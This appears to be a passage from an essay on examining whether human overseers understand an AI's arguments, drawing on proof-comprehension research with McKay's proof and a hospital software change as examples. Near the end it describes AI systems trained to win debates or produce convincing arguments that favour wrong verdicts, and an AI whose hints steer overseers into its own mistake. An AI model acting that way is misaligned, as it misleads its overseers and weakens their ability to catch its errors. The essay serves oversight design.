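The overseer can still use the AI while studying. When the test is to rebuild an argument after reading it, the overseer needs the AI's argument at that stage anyway, and asking questions about it can help. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with help from ChatGPT, help from human tutors or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though its gains did not differ significantly from those of the human-tutor group.

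The kind of help the overseer asks for seems to matter more than whether an AI is available. Among the programmers with AI, those who asked it for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged under 40%. These groups had only two to seven people each, and again the participants had chosen their own methods. Maier and colleagues provide slightly better evidence. They randomly assigned some participants to get a short message after each problem about how much of the work they had handed over. These participants asked for fewer complete answers and did somewhat better alone, although the improvement in working alone was only just significant.

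An examiner should therefore let overseers study with whatever they like, but tell them beforehand that they will have to rebuild the argument alone. Maier and colleagues gave this warning and Liu and colleagues didn't, which may partly explain why the UK group with AI lost so little ground. When overseers rebuild an argument from hints, they have no argument to study first, so the examiner only has to decide what help to allow during the test besides the hints, which an AI may have written.

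### Help during the test

A useful rule is to let a tool take over what Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) call "incidental difficulty", such as working out intermediate values, and leave readers to understand why each step of a proof holds and why the proof needs it. Their tool, described in *Explorable Proofs*, links each step of a written proof to a version in Lean, so that readers can run the proof on their own numbers. In a small study with 16 people, those who used the tool answered questions about a proof better, and an instructor preferred their descriptions of it to descriptions written with a chatbot's help.

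In a rebuilding test, the overseer should have to supply the tree of goals and the reasons for its splits. Aids that can't supply either can stay.

**Paper** should stay. The overseer puts everything on the page, and an examiner who took it away would mostly be testing working memory.

**A calculator** can stay too. In the double-booking case, the person being tested can use it to work out how likely a clean trial would be at the old rate, but they still have to think of making that comparison. It should be a plain calculator rather than a phone, which can also run a chatbot.

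**Textbooks** let an overseer look up a definition or a standard theorem, which competent people do all the time. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz for much the same reason, since a programmer can fix a syntax error with a quick search. The examiner only has to make sure the book doesn't contain the argument. An algebra textbook might well include McKay's proof, but no book will contain an argument an AI produced last week. The closed-book exam in Turkey was stricter than a test for overseers needs to be.

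**The overseer's own notes** are harder to decide about. Writing good notes takes understanding, and an overseer who has to defend a decision six months later will naturally look at them. But notes can also be a copy of the AI's outline, and allowing those would give the overseer the argument again. One solution is to have the overseer write a first answer without notes, then add to it in a different colour with the notes open, so the marker can see which parts were written with their help. If there is time for only one attempt, the examiner can allow notes on the background but should remove notes on the argument.

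**A proof checker** such as Lean gives no reason for taking a step, so in principle it could stay. An overseer who rebuilds McKay's proof in Lean would still have to think of the triples. However, Lean also has commands that search for a proof of a small step, and someone can try one step after another until the program accepts something. The examiner should switch off any AI features and ask for the plan in words first. Most overseers can't write Lean in any case, and it is no help with a question like whether one hour of replay is enough. (Using a formal certificate for parts of an argument that nobody can rebuild is a different matter.)

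**A colleague** is often available, and Bodkin et al. allow for this in their proposed audits, where one member of a team can answer for the others. But if the colleague explains why the lock served two purposes, the test measures the colleague's understanding instead of the overseer's. If two people approve a verdict jointly, it makes sense to test them jointly. Otherwise, a colleague may supply facts, such as where to find the list of programs with write permission, but the overseer should supply the reasons.

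**A different AI** is most useful while the overseer is studying. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models and asking them what is wrong with it. Idrissi finds their objections useful but doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation, because different models' errors are not independent. During the test, a different AI has to be taken away because, like the original one, it could write the whole answer.

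Examiners also have to check that overseers aren't using the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Participants complied only after the researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens. Examiners would learn almost nothing from a rebuilding test that overseers complete at their own desks and send in by email.

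### Why test people without the tools they work with?

The hospital engineer will never have to approve a change without a computer, and before long may never have to do so without an AI, so it can seem perverse to test whether the engineer could. People have always thought with tools and relied on each other's knowledge. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) points out that laypeople's understanding of how the world works is coarse and full of gaps, and suggests that scientists may not be so different. He argues that science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to use what other people understand. An overseer might likewise be able to rely on an AI's understanding.

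This objection is correct for most tools, so the engineer can keep the paper and the calculator. It doesn't hold for the AI that produced the verdict, because part of the overseer's job is to notice when that AI is wrong. An engineer who can judge the argument about the lock only by asking the AI more questions will end up approving whatever the AI can defend.

The students in Turkey had this problem. When the researchers repeatedly asked the plain chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, only 51% of its answers were right, and 42% contained faulty reasoning. The estimates in the earlier version of the paper imply that students with the chatbot would score about nine points lower than students without AI on a problem where the chatbot's reasoning was always faulty. If they had recognised the bad answers and relied on their own work instead, they should have done roughly as well as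 the students without AI.

A much more reliable AI would make such cases rarer, but someone would still have to check whether it stayed reliable. Idrissi notes that a system might perform differently after an update or on a new subject, and that people who stop checking have no way of knowing. Checking requires some people who can find a mistake without relying on the system that made it.

This reply to the objection is weaker wherever something other than the overseer can catch the errors, as Lean does for the steps of a proof.

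The reply also supports testing whether overseers can notice errors without the AI, which is not quite the same as rebuilding an argument. An engineer who reads the on-screen explanation of the lock and asks "doesn't the nightly import write to those records too?" may have found a serious mistake without rebuilding anything. None of these experiments measured whether people who can reproduce an argument are better at finding its faults. They probably are, since someone who knows what each step is for has a good idea of what would break it, but nobody has shown this for overseers.

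## Choosing between rebuilding after reading and rebuilding from hints

The form of the test may affect whether an engineer thinks of the nightly import. An engineer who has studied the AI's explanation of the lock has read that only one program writes to the appointment records, and may just repeat that. An engineer working from hints has to go through the programs and list the ones that write to the records, and would probably find the import that way.

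People who rebuild an argument after reading it can pass because they memorised the text, while people who rebuild it from hints can fail because they didn't think of an idea they would have understood at once if they had read it. Most of the detail in the procedures is meant to reduce one of these problems. The suggested time limit and delay are partly guesses.

### The two procedures

Rebuilding after reading could go like this:

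1. The examiner warns the overseer that they will have to rebuild the argument alone, then hands over the verdict and the AI's full argument.
2. The overseer studies the argument for as long as they like, with whatever help they like, and decides whether to approve the verdict. The examiner records how long this takes.
3. The examiner takes away the AI, the argument and any notes on it.
4. A day later, the overseer gets the verdict and a blank page, plus the bare facts if the verdict rests on evidence. They write down the main goals of the argument first, then the steps under each.
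5. The examiner asks why the argument splits each goal as it does, then changes one condition and asks what happens.

The overseer needs plenty of reading time. Weber's (2012) *Mathematicians' perspectives on their pedagogical practice with respect to proof* asked nine mathematicians how long students should spend on two textbook proofs of about ten lines each. One thought five minutes was enough for the easier proof, that √2 is irrational. The others said between fifteen minutes and two hours. Most AI arguments that need an overseer's approval will be longer than ten lines.

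In rebuilding from hints, more of the work comes before the test:

1. Someone who understands the argument writes out its tree of goals and a list of hints, from vague to specific.
2. The overseer sees the verdict and whatever it is about, such as the code or the trial data, but never the AI's argument. The examiner says that the verdict may be wrong.
3. The overseer works alone for perhaps twenty minutes, and after that can ask for a hint at any time. The examiner reads out the next hint exactly as written and notes when.
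4. Once the overseer has an argument, or the hints run out, they write up what they have.
5. The examiner asks the same kinds of follow-up question, then shows the overseer the AI's argument and asks whether they still agree with the verdict.

Rebuilding from hints needs no delay, since the overseer has no text to memorise. The overseer does need access to the system the argument is about, because no hint about the lock will help an engineer who can't find out which programs write to the records.

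### The danger of memorising

Weber also asked the nine mathematicians how they find out whether students have understood a proof. All nine regularly taught courses on proof, and Weber thinks the selection method favoured people who reflect on their teaching. Two still had no reliable way to test understanding. Two others asked students to reproduce the proof in an exam, which is the simplest form of rebuilding after reading. The other five asked students to prove a similar theorem, for instance that √3 is not a fraction.

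Several interviewees admitted that their methods were weak. One who asked students for known proofs realised during the interview that they "might have just memorized how to do that particular proof". Another said, about asking for a similar proof, "that's the minimal level of understanding and that's the one we like to test".

Later researchers cite Cowen (1991) and Conradie and Frith (2000) for the criticism that exams on proofs reward recall. But Cowen's paper, *Teaching and Testing Mathematics Reading*, is more about reading than about exams on known proofs. When Cowen asks students to read a problem and explain it, most "simply recite the same words back again". Cowen's remedy was to put an unfamiliar theorem and its proof on the exam, followed by a question that students could answer only if they had understood the proof.

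One of Cowen's theorems states that if 2m = n² + 1 for positive whole numbers m and n, then m is the sum of two squares. The proof shows that n must be odd, so it can be written as 2k + 1, which gives m = k² + (k + 1)². On the exam, students must use the fact that 2 × 3785 = 87² + 1 to write 3785 as a sum of two squares. The theorem implies that this is possible but doesn't include a method. Cowen left the formula out of the theorem so that students would have to get it from the proof. Here n is 87, so k is 43, and the answer is 43² + 44².

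An examiner can ask the same kind of question about McKay's proof, such as how many rotation classes of three there are if a group has 12 members and x³ = 1 has 9 solutions in it. Someone who knows only the theorem can tell that the number of solutions is a multiple of 3. Someone who knows the proof can work out that there are 12² = 144 triples with product 1, that 9 of them are alone in their class, and that the other 135 form 45 classes. But an overseer who had memorised r + 3s = n² could also get 45. Cowen's question has a similar weakness, since a student can find the last line of the proof and put in the numbers. Cowen was convinced that teaching and testing reading helped students, but had not compared classes to check.

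### Making memorising harder

The simplest countermeasure is a delay between reading and rebuilding. Bickerton and Sangwin (2020), in *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof*, suggest why this might work. They conjecture that an efficient way to remember many proofs is to remember the overall structure and how to use any "gadgets", their word for objects built specially for a proof. A competent person should be able to rebuild nearly the whole proof from those. For McKay's proof, the structure is counting one set in two ways, and the gadget is the set of triples with product 1. An overseer who remembers both can work out the 36 and the r + 3s again. Someone who learned the proof as a string of sentences has much more to remember, and will probably have forgotten some of it by the next day.

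That is still a conjecture, and a delay has drawbacks. Either the approval has to wait or the test comes after the decision, when the change may already be running in the hospital. Overseers can also use the time to rehearse. After a long delay, people who understood the argument but forgot it will fail, which matters if the examiner wants to know whether they understood it when they signed. A day seems a reasonable compromise for an argument of a page or two.

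*Changing the notation* takes almost no effort, but it stops only the crudest memorising. Fukawa-Connelly's *Thoughts on learning advanced mathematics* (2005) describes a university algebra class in which the lecturer proved a result about a system based on the number 7. A student who then had to prove the same result for 10 went to the board and changed each 7 in the lecturer's proof to a 10 by drawing a 1 and rounding the 7 into a 0. New notation can also confuse people who understand the argument. Bickerton and Sangwin cite a study of mathematical reading in which the use of symbols affected comprehension more than the mathematics did.

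*Altering the claim* is better if the examiner picks the alteration well. The risk is that students can write a similar proof by changing the names of the variables, which one of Weber's mathematicians called the "alphabet soup problem". Replacing the 3 in McKay's proof with a 5 carries this risk, because the same proof works with 5 in place of 3.

A more useful alteration makes the claim false. Suppose g is one of the three swaps in the group of six rearrangements, and the overseer is asked whether McKay's argument shows that the number of solutions to x³ = g is a multiple of 3. Replacing 1 with g throughout gives something that looks like a proof. There are still 36 triples with product g, and rotation still seems to sort them into classes of one or three. But in this group x³ is x for a swap and 1 for anything else, so the only solution is g itself. The proof fails because rotation can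 change the product. If h is another swap, the triple (h, 1, hg) has product g, because doing h twice changes nothing, but rotating it gives (1, hg, h), whose product is the third swap. Rotation is certain to preserve the product when the product is 1, and an overseer who finds this has understood why McKay chose 1.

This test puts the burden on the examiner, who has to find an alteration that matters and work out the right answer. It also covers only the part of the argument that the alteration affects. It requires more than following the original argument, so an overseer who doesn't spot the problem with rotation in ten minutes shouldn't fail for that alone.

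Whatever other countermeasures an examiner uses, they should always ask why the argument takes each step. Fukawa-Connelly describes a student called Erica, whom Weber had interviewed for an earlier paper. Erica could write a correct proof that the sequence (n − 1)/n has limit 1 by copying the pattern of her lecturer's examples, so she would have passed any test that looked only at the written proof. But when Weber asked why the proof established the limit, she couldn't answer, and she turned out to understand very little about limits.

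For McKay's proof, that means asking why he used triples, and for the lock, asking why the number of writing programs matters. The examiner must know the argument well enough to judge an unexpected answer, and marking is slower and less uniform. von Maltitz, in *Teaching mathematical statistics*, describes interviewing university students in a similar way, as if they were applying for a job, so that they can't rely on cramming. Overseers could also learn stock answers if the examiner always asked the same questions.

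### Preparing people to read

Another approach is to teach overseers to retain more than the wording when they read. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, tested such training on 76 mathematics undergraduates. A randomly chosen half spent about 20 minutes on slides that taught them to identify the key ideas in each line of a proof and explain the line using earlier lines or what they already knew. The other half read about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then studied a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, commented aloud on each line, and took a written test.

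The trained students scored higher by 0.95 standard deviations, a large effect for 20 minutes' work. (*How to Read Proofs*, a version of the training for students, reports a 30% improvement in one study.) On average they gave 11.5 explanations that connected a line to a definition, an earlier line or the goal of the proof, compared with 5.8 for the other students. They also made fewer comments like "OK, this makes sense". The booklet Loughborough University now offers teaches students to distinguish real explanations from such comments and from paraphrase. An overseer who learned that distinction might notice when they were about to sign only because an argument seemed to make sense.

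In a further experiment, Hodds and colleagues used a 15-minute version in a lecture and found that the benefit was still present in a second test 20 days after the first. The second test used a different proof, so it measured whether the reading skill lasted rather than whether students remembered an argument.

The training is less certain to help with a rebuilding test. In the experiment with 76 students, the proof stayed in view while they answered, so nobody had to write it out unaided. Hodds and colleagues also expected the method to suit proofs unusually well, because each claim follows from earlier ones and a careful reader can find the connection. An argument for releasing a software fix has connections that the reader can't deduce, such as the one between the replayed hour and the busy clinics. Still, a rebuilding test asks for the reasons that connect the steps, and the training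 makes people look for those reasons. It takes 20 minutes per person, so it seems worth trying before building anything more elaborate.

The way the AI presents its argument could work against this. Hodds and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with *e-Proofs*, slides that highlight parts of a proof while a recorded voice explains them. Students who studied an e-Proof retained less than students who spent the same time on the plain text, perhaps because they didn't have to work out their own explanations. An AI that annotates every line may also cause overseers to retain less. They can avoid this by trying to explain each step themselves before they ask about it.

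Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) studied *structured proofs*, which put the main ideas first and the details underneath. According to Hodds and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that students who read structured proofs were better at summarising the key ideas and slightly worse on other questions, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant. The headings of a structured argument show its tree of goals, so an overseer can earn the marks for tracking by remembering the headings. If the AI's argument came in that form, more of the marks should depend on the reasons for each split.

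### When hints test the wrong talent

Rebuilding from hints removes the memorising problem, but it can test whether an overseer is inventive instead of whether they understand the argument. To rebuild McKay's proof from the theorem alone, an overseer would have to invent it. Mathematicians had known Cauchy's theorem for more than a century when McKay published this proof, so failing to come up with it in an afternoon is weak evidence that someone lacks understanding.

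Graded hints are meant to deal with this. Here is a list of three for McKay's proof with p = 3:

| Hint | What it gives away | What the overseer still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count one set in two ways. | The overall structure | The set, both counts and the conclusion |
| 2. Use the triples with product 1. | The set | Both counts, the conclusion and a reason for choosing this set |
| 3. Rotate them. | The way to get the second count | Why the classes have one or three members, which ones match solutions, and the arithmetic |

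The second hint gives away the inventive step. (For a general prime p, the hint would be "use lists of p members with product 1".) An overseer who finishes after the first hint has either discovered the set of triples or met the proof before, and the examiner should ask which. One who finishes after the second has still noticed that the third entry of each triple is determined by the first two, found the rotation, and seen why it matters that 3 is prime. After the third hint, the overseer mostly has to follow definitions carefully, which is closer to verifying the proof than to planning it.

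So the number of hints alone doesn't show how well someone did. Someone who needed two hints here did better than someone who needs two on an argument where the first hint gives away the main idea. The examiner should record which hint the overseer had reached and which nodes of the tree the hints had already supplied. If the aim is to test comprehension, it makes sense to provide both the structure and the gadget at the start. Bickerton and Sangwin think a competent person needs these two things to rebuild the proof. An overseer who had read the proof would remember roughly the same things, so providing them makes the two forms of the test fairly similar.

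If the examiner hands over the set of triples, they can't see whether the overseer would have chosen it. They can partly make up for this by asking afterwards why it was a sensible choice. Or they can give another hint first, such as "Try p = 2 first, and look at where the 1s fall in the group's multiplication table." This leads the overseer towards the triples and gives a reason for using them, but the overseer still has to find them. One of Weber's mathematicians does much the same in lectures on a proof about sequences that never decrease and stay below some ceiling. The written proof introduces the limit without showing where it comes from, so this mathematician draws the ceiling as a line and lowers it as far as the sequence allows.

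Routine arguments have the opposite problem, because people can rebuild them without understanding much. Fukawa-Connelly describes a program Weber wrote that used a small set of algebra definitions and theorems to work forward from a statement's assumptions towards its conclusion. It proved 13 of 16 statements that suited this approach, and Weber found that students could learn to follow the same procedure without thinking. The procedure did not work for proofs that need a new construction, like McKay's. A pass on a routine argument may therefore reflect practice at a standard method, and the examiner again has to ask why.

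Rebuilding from hints best suits arguments that lie somewhere in between, such as the one about the lock. Any competent engineer who wants to remove a lock should think to ask what it was for, so a hint to ask this gives away very little, while finding the answer for this particular system takes real work. An overseer who had to be told that the lock had two jobs, and which program now does each of them, would have shown a weakness that matters in their own work.

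### Who writes the hints

Each hint is a piece of the tree, so one person must study and understand the AI's argument properly before anyone else can rebuild it from hints. Writing the hints is a demanding exercise for that person too. When Bickerton and Sangwin wrote questions about well-known proofs, they kept finding subtle points that they had trouble following, and they attributed this to knowing the proofs too well. They concluded that anyone writing such questions has to rediscover every level of the proof.

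People who understand an argument also tend to say too much when giving hints. In another class that Fukawa-Connelly observed, students had to show that two number systems differ in structure, one made by adding √2 to the fractions and the other by adding √3. Some had asked the lecturer for help. In the next class, the lecturer told everyone to write √2 = a + b√3, square both sides and solve for √3, which would make √3 a fraction, an impossible result. The students only had to write this in symbols. Such help is kind to a struggling student but would ruin a test. Examiners should fix the wording of the hints beforehand and try them on someone who hasn't seen the argument.

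Letting the AI write the hints would bring its help back into a test meant to exclude it, although it could write ten for every verdict in seconds. If the AI adjusts its hints to each overseer's attempts, the result depends on how well it tutors, and a good enough tutor could get almost anyone to the end. Even a fixed list would reflect the AI's view of the problem. Suppose the AI had overlooked the nightly import, which also writes to the records. Its second hint might be "Find the one program that writes to the records", and an overseer who trusted the hint would stop looking after finding one. The overseer would then have rebuilt the AI's mistake along with its argument, and the examiner would have lost the main advantage of keeping the argument hidden.

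A sensible compromise is for the AI to draft the hints and for a person who has checked the argument to rewrite them, removing any factual claim that the overseer should establish. For example, "Find out which programs write to the records" is a much better hint than the AI's version. A different AI can't replace that person because it could make the same mistake.

### Gaps and shuffled lines

Some formats fall between showing the whole argument and showing only hints. The overseer gets most of the argument and has to repair it. In a *gap-filling* task, the examiner removes some steps or reasons. Teachers often remove more each time until the student writes the whole argument.

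How hard it is to fill a gap depends on what is missing. If the examiner blanks out the number 36 in McKay's proof, the overseer has to do a small calculation. If the reason why rotation keeps the product at 1 is missing, the overseer has to understand a step. If the sentence that introduces the triples is missing, the task is nearly as hard as inventing the proof, unless later lines mention triples, which makes it trivial. Bickerton and Sangwin point out that a ready-made template takes most of the decisions away from students. In one of their online exercises, students complete a proof whose structure is already on the screen, so they supply some algebra and choose one justification from a list.

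Their results also show how well people can do using surface clues. They took a proof that every increasing sequence with an upper bound has a limit, and removed its mention of the axiom that guarantees a least upper bound. First-year students, with the proof in front of them, had to say which line used that axiom. Of the 344 who responded, 243 (about 71%) were right. 76% correctly identified the line that first used the assumption that the sequence is bounded, but a colleague pointed out that this was the first line containing the word "bounded". When the students had to select the correct statements about a bounded sequence from a list of five, only 25% chose exactly the right two.

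These were mostly questions about locating a step, which is easier than writing one. Some of Bickerton and Sangwin's other questions invited students to explain their answers, and many students gave the right answer for a wrong reason, or a wrong answer with good reasoning. An examiner who uses gaps should therefore make overseers write the missing reason in their own words. Bickerton and Sangwin also propose giving students the structure of a proof and the details of its gadget, and asking them to complete the rest. This would be the closest of their formats to a rebuilding test, but they don't report trying it.

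In a *reordering* task, the overseer gets every line of the argument in shuffled order and has to restore the order. The task is quick, and a computer can mark it if it accepts every order that makes sense. It tests whether the overseer can see which lines depend on which, a large part of tracking the plan, but not whether they understand why the plan is a good one. The examiner can remove words like "so" and "therefore", which reveal some of the order, and add a false line or two. A good false line would be "Rotating a triple never changes its product", which is true of the triples in the proof but not of triples in general.

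Both formats are weaker tests than rebuilding because they show the overseer most of the argument again. They are useful for practice or for finding out early that someone doesn't understand the argument. An examiner can set several in the time one rebuilding test takes.

### Which form for which purpose

An examiner who wants to know whether a person understood what they approved should use rebuilding after reading, with a delay and questions about why. The person approved the verdict because of a particular argument, and this form tests whether they understood that argument. It also avoids penalising them for being less inventive than the person or AI that produced it.

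Rebuilding from hints is the better way to test whether people can still reach a sound judgment without the AI's account. The hints should come from a person and should reveal any step that a competent professional couldn't be expected to invent. This method also gives the verdict some independent scrutiny, which an overseer who has already absorbed the AI's reasoning is less able to provide.

One person can take both tests, but only if the hints come first, because people can't choose to forget an argument they have read. Trying the hints first may also improve the reading. Bickerton and Sangwin list strategies that Weber collected from interviews with students, and one of them is to try to prove a theorem before reading its proof. If two people are available, it is simpler to give each of them one test. At the hospital, the engineer on duty would study the AI's explanation and rebuild it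 the next morning. A colleague who had never seen the explanation would get the code, the verdict and a list of hints beginning with "What was the lock for?"

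## What a pass or a fail shows, compared with other tests

Rebuilding is the strictest of the tests in the sense that the overseer has to supply the most. People often call a test strict in another sense, that anyone who passes it would also pass the easier ones, just as someone who can run ten kilometres can run five. If rebuilding were strict in that sense too, an examiner could skip every other question once the engineer had rebuilt the argument about the lock.

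Rebuilding an AI's argument without help is an unreliable test of understanding. Some people pass but can't apply the argument to an example or notice that it is wrong, and others fail even though they understand it.

### Seven aspects of understanding a proof

In *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012) divide the comprehension of a proof into seven aspects. The first three are local, meaning that they concern only one statement or a few neighbouring ones. The other four concern the proof as a whole. They developed the model from a review of earlier research and interviews with mathematicians, and they illustrate it with a proof in number theory. The questions below apply it to McKay's proof with p = 3, which sorts triples of rearrangements by rotation and counts them in two ways.

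| Aspect | A question about McKay's proof | Does rebuilding cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | What does it mean for two triples to be in the same class? | Partly, because people can use a term correctly without being able to explain it |
| Logical status of statements and proof framework | Does the proof assume that x³ = 1 has a solution besides 1, or establish it? | Mostly |
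| Justification of claims | Why does rotating a triple keep its product at 1? | Yes, if the marker insists on reasons |
| Summarising via high-level ideas | What is the main idea, in two sentences? | Mostly, though a list of steps can leave the main idea unclear |
| Identifying the modular structure | How do the two counts fit together? | Yes |
| Transferring the ideas or methods to another context | Can you use the same method to show that a³ − a is a multiple of 3 for every positive whole number a? | No |
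| Illustrating with examples | Can you give a triple that is not alone in its class, and list the rest of the class? | No |

The last row is easy to underestimate. Suppose an overseer correctly writes that a triple either has three equal entries or has three different rotations. The examiner then asks about (s, s, 1), where s is a swap, and the overseer says it is alone in its class because two of its entries are the same. But it rotates to (s, 1, s) and (1, s, s), so the class has three members. The overseer had learned a true sentence without clearly understanding what rotation does to a triple, and the written answer didn't reveal this.

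The transfer question is harder. To answer it, the overseer can imagine strings of three beads, each in one of *a* colours. There are *a*³ strings. The *a* strings of a single colour stay the same when rotated, and the others fall into classes of three, so *a*³ − *a* is a multiple of 3. (With two colours there are eight strings, of which two are alone and six form two classes.) The overseer has to see that the rotation idea doesn't depend on rearrangements. Davies (2019), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, a doctoral thesis on assessing proof, cites a 2012 study by Shepherd and colleagues in which high-achieving mathematics students had significant trouble applying what they had just read to a closely related problem. So someone who fails the transfer question may still have understood the original proof.

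If an examiner follows up a rebuilt argument by asking what happens when a condition changes, the answer will show some of what the last two rows describe. But that evidence comes from the follow-up question, which the examiner could also ask someone who has the proof in front of them.

Mejia-Ramos and colleagues mention two more kinds of comprehension that mathematicians brought up and the education literature had not discussed: recognising where a proof stops being routine, and seeing why the obvious approach fails. For McKay's proof, an examiner could ask why it isn't enough to pair each rearrangement with its inverse, which works for p = 2. The rearrangements left without a partner are the ones with x² = 1, so the pairing gives no information about solutions of x³ = 1. A rebuilt proof rarely includes this, since a finished argument leaves out failed approaches. An overseer rebuilding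 from hints may well try the pairing first and find out why it fails.

### Multiple-choice tests and summaries

In 2017 Mejia-Ramos and another group of colleagues published multiple-choice tests on three proofs, which Davies believes are the first rigorously developed measures of proof comprehension. They interviewed students and mathematicians, tried each test on 152 to 201 students, and cut it from 20 questions to 12. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a test's questions rank the same people, was above .7 for all three tests, and researchers usually treat .7 as acceptable. A high alpha is necessary for a good test but doesn't establish that the questions measure understanding.

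One of the tests was less reliable with a new group of students. When undergraduates at an English university took it, they averaged about 4 out of 12 and alpha fell to .53. By contrast, in the University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a lecturer who wrote multiple-choice questions from the same seven aspects for a third-year course reports a mean of around 75%. The students and the questions both differed, so the scores don't show which group understood more. An overseer's score on a new set of questions would be just as hard to interpret. Bickerton and Sangwin's checklist for breaking down a proof into questions that a computer can mark makes it easier to write a set for a new argument, but it doesn't help interpret the scores.

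The English students took that test as part of a study of proof summaries that Davies ran with two colleagues. After the multiple-choice questions, 143 students had to summarise the same proof in no more than 40 words, with the proof still in front of them. The proof shows that no list can contain all the numbers between 0 and 1. It assumes that such a list exists and constructs a number that differs from every entry, which is a contradiction.

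Summaries are difficult to mark against fixed criteria, so 11 judges, all with or working towards a doctorate in mathematics, chose the better of two summaries at a time. A statistical model turned the 1,573 choices into a score for each summary. This method, *comparative judgement*, relies on the observation that people are better at comparing two things than at marking each one. The scores had a reliability of .86, which researchers interpret much like alpha.

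The judges favoured summaries that mentioned the constructed number and its absence from the list. Mentioning that there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1 did not raise a summary's score. So the judges were rewarding roughly what a marker would look for near the top of a proof's tree of goals. They may also have been rewarding style. Davies and Jones (2021), in *Assessing proof reading comprehension using summaries*, interviewed mathematicians about how they compared summaries of this proof and found that the mathematicians often applied the conventions of ordinary proof-writing. Markers of rebuilt arguments could easily do the same, and mark down an engineer who understands the lock but writes about it informally.

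### What the low correlations mean

The summary scores correlated only weakly with the students' other results. The correlation was .28 with the multiple-choice test (using the seven questions that agreed with each other best) and .23 with final course marks. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that either score exactly predicts the other. The multiple-choice score therefore accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the summary scores (.28 squared). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a student in the top half on the multiple-choice test has about a 59% chance of being in the top half on the summary, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

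The correlation is low partly because of noise, which makes any two measures look less related than they are. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The seven questions had an alpha of .61, so the corrected correlation is .28 ÷ √(.86 × .61), or about .39. This is still far below what two tests of the same thing would give.

The weak correlation between the two tests can't show whether either is bad, or which one. Recognising a right answer differs from producing one, and most of these students had probably never had to summarise a proof in 40 words. The multiple-choice test did correlate at .55 with course marks, but this could be partly because it resembles an ordinary university test.

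The low correlation with course marks matters less for overseers, because an examiner wants to know whether the engineer understood this argument, not how good the engineer is at engineering in general. Davies studied summaries of three proofs and concludes that the scores reflect comprehension of the particular proof but are unrelated to more general measures of mathematical performance.

The figures show that one test can't replace the other when the decision is about one person. None of the students had to rebuild the proof, so we don't know whether a rebuilding test would agree better with the summaries, with the multiple-choice questions or with neither. Closer agreement with the summaries seems more likely, since people have to produce those too.

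### Could a cheap test stand in for an expensive one?

Davies argues that the seven aspects of proof comprehension measure a single dimension in early undergraduate mathematics, so students who are better at explaining the terms in a proof also tend to be better at summarising and applying it. If that is right and also holds for overseers, an examiner could ask a few quick questions instead of having them rebuild the argument.

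Part of the evidence is a preliminary study by Mejia-Ramos and Weber, in which fewer than 150 students took all three multiple-choice tests. The scores on any two tests correlated strongly. Mejia-Ramos and Weber suggested that this supports the idea of a single dimension, but said that it needed more work. Davies admits that, oddly, the idea seems to make recalling a definition equivalent to summarising the main ideas.

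A single dimension requires only that the same people do well on both tasks, even if the tasks differ in difficulty and involve different thinking. But strong correlations between whole tests can't show whether there is only one dimension. If each test mixes questions on several aspects, people who are good at definitions but poor at summaries would get middling scores on all three tests, and the scores would still correlate. Researchers would have to score each aspect separately and compare the results. The correlation of .28 between summaries and multiple-choice answers is only weak evidence against a single dimension, given the problems with the multiple-choice test.

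Even if Davies is right about students, I would not expect the result to carry over easily to the engineers on one hospital's rota. First-year students differ a great deal in how well they read proofs, and when general ability varies that much, people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. The engineers are much more alike, so whether one of them passes may depend mainly on whether they gave this particular argument enough time on a busy afternoon.

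A correlation that is good enough for comparing groups can also be too weak for judging individuals. If two tests correlated at .8, about one person in five would score in the top half on one and the bottom half on the other. Correlations also come from students who had no reason to prepare for one test instead of the other. If a hospital let engineers qualify by answering five multiple-choice questions, they would learn to answer that kind of question, probably with the AI's help, and the score would no longer measure much else.

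A quick test is a sensible way to find teams that need more attention, or to catch people who plainly haven't read the argument, but it isn't good enough to certify that an individual engineer understood a given approval.

### Passing with an argument that is wrong

A *false pass* is a pass by someone who doesn't understand the argument. The usual cause is rote recall, and the main defences against it are delaying the test and asking questions about why. Neither helps much when the overseer understands the argument but the argument is unsound.

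Suppose again that the AI has missed the nightly import. The engineer believes its claim that only one program writes to the records. The next morning, the engineer rebuilds the whole argument and correctly adds that the change would be unsafe if a second program wrote to the records. The marker can't fault any of it. But the nightly import is a second such program, so the engineer has approved a change that will damage records.

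By Hamami and Morris's standard, this engineer probably understands the AI's argument. The pass is false only if someone takes it to mean that the engineer would have noticed a mistake. Rebuilding an argument offers some protection against bad reasoning, because an overseer who has to derive a step may discover that it doesn't follow. It offers much less protection against a false premise, which an overseer can repeat as easily as a true one, or against a consideration that the AI left out.

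The danger grows if AI systems learn to produce arguments that people find convincing. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this problem in debates between AI systems. A model may correctly judge one answer most likely from patterns it can't put into words, while a second answer is easier to defend. Training the model to win debates could then push it towards the second answer. Training it to produce arguments that overseers can rebuild might have a similar effect, because a clear argument for a wrong verdict would score better than a messy argument for the right one.

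### Planted flaws

The remedy is to test overseers on flawed arguments. An examiner alters an argument so that its conclusion no longer follows, then asks the overseer to judge it.

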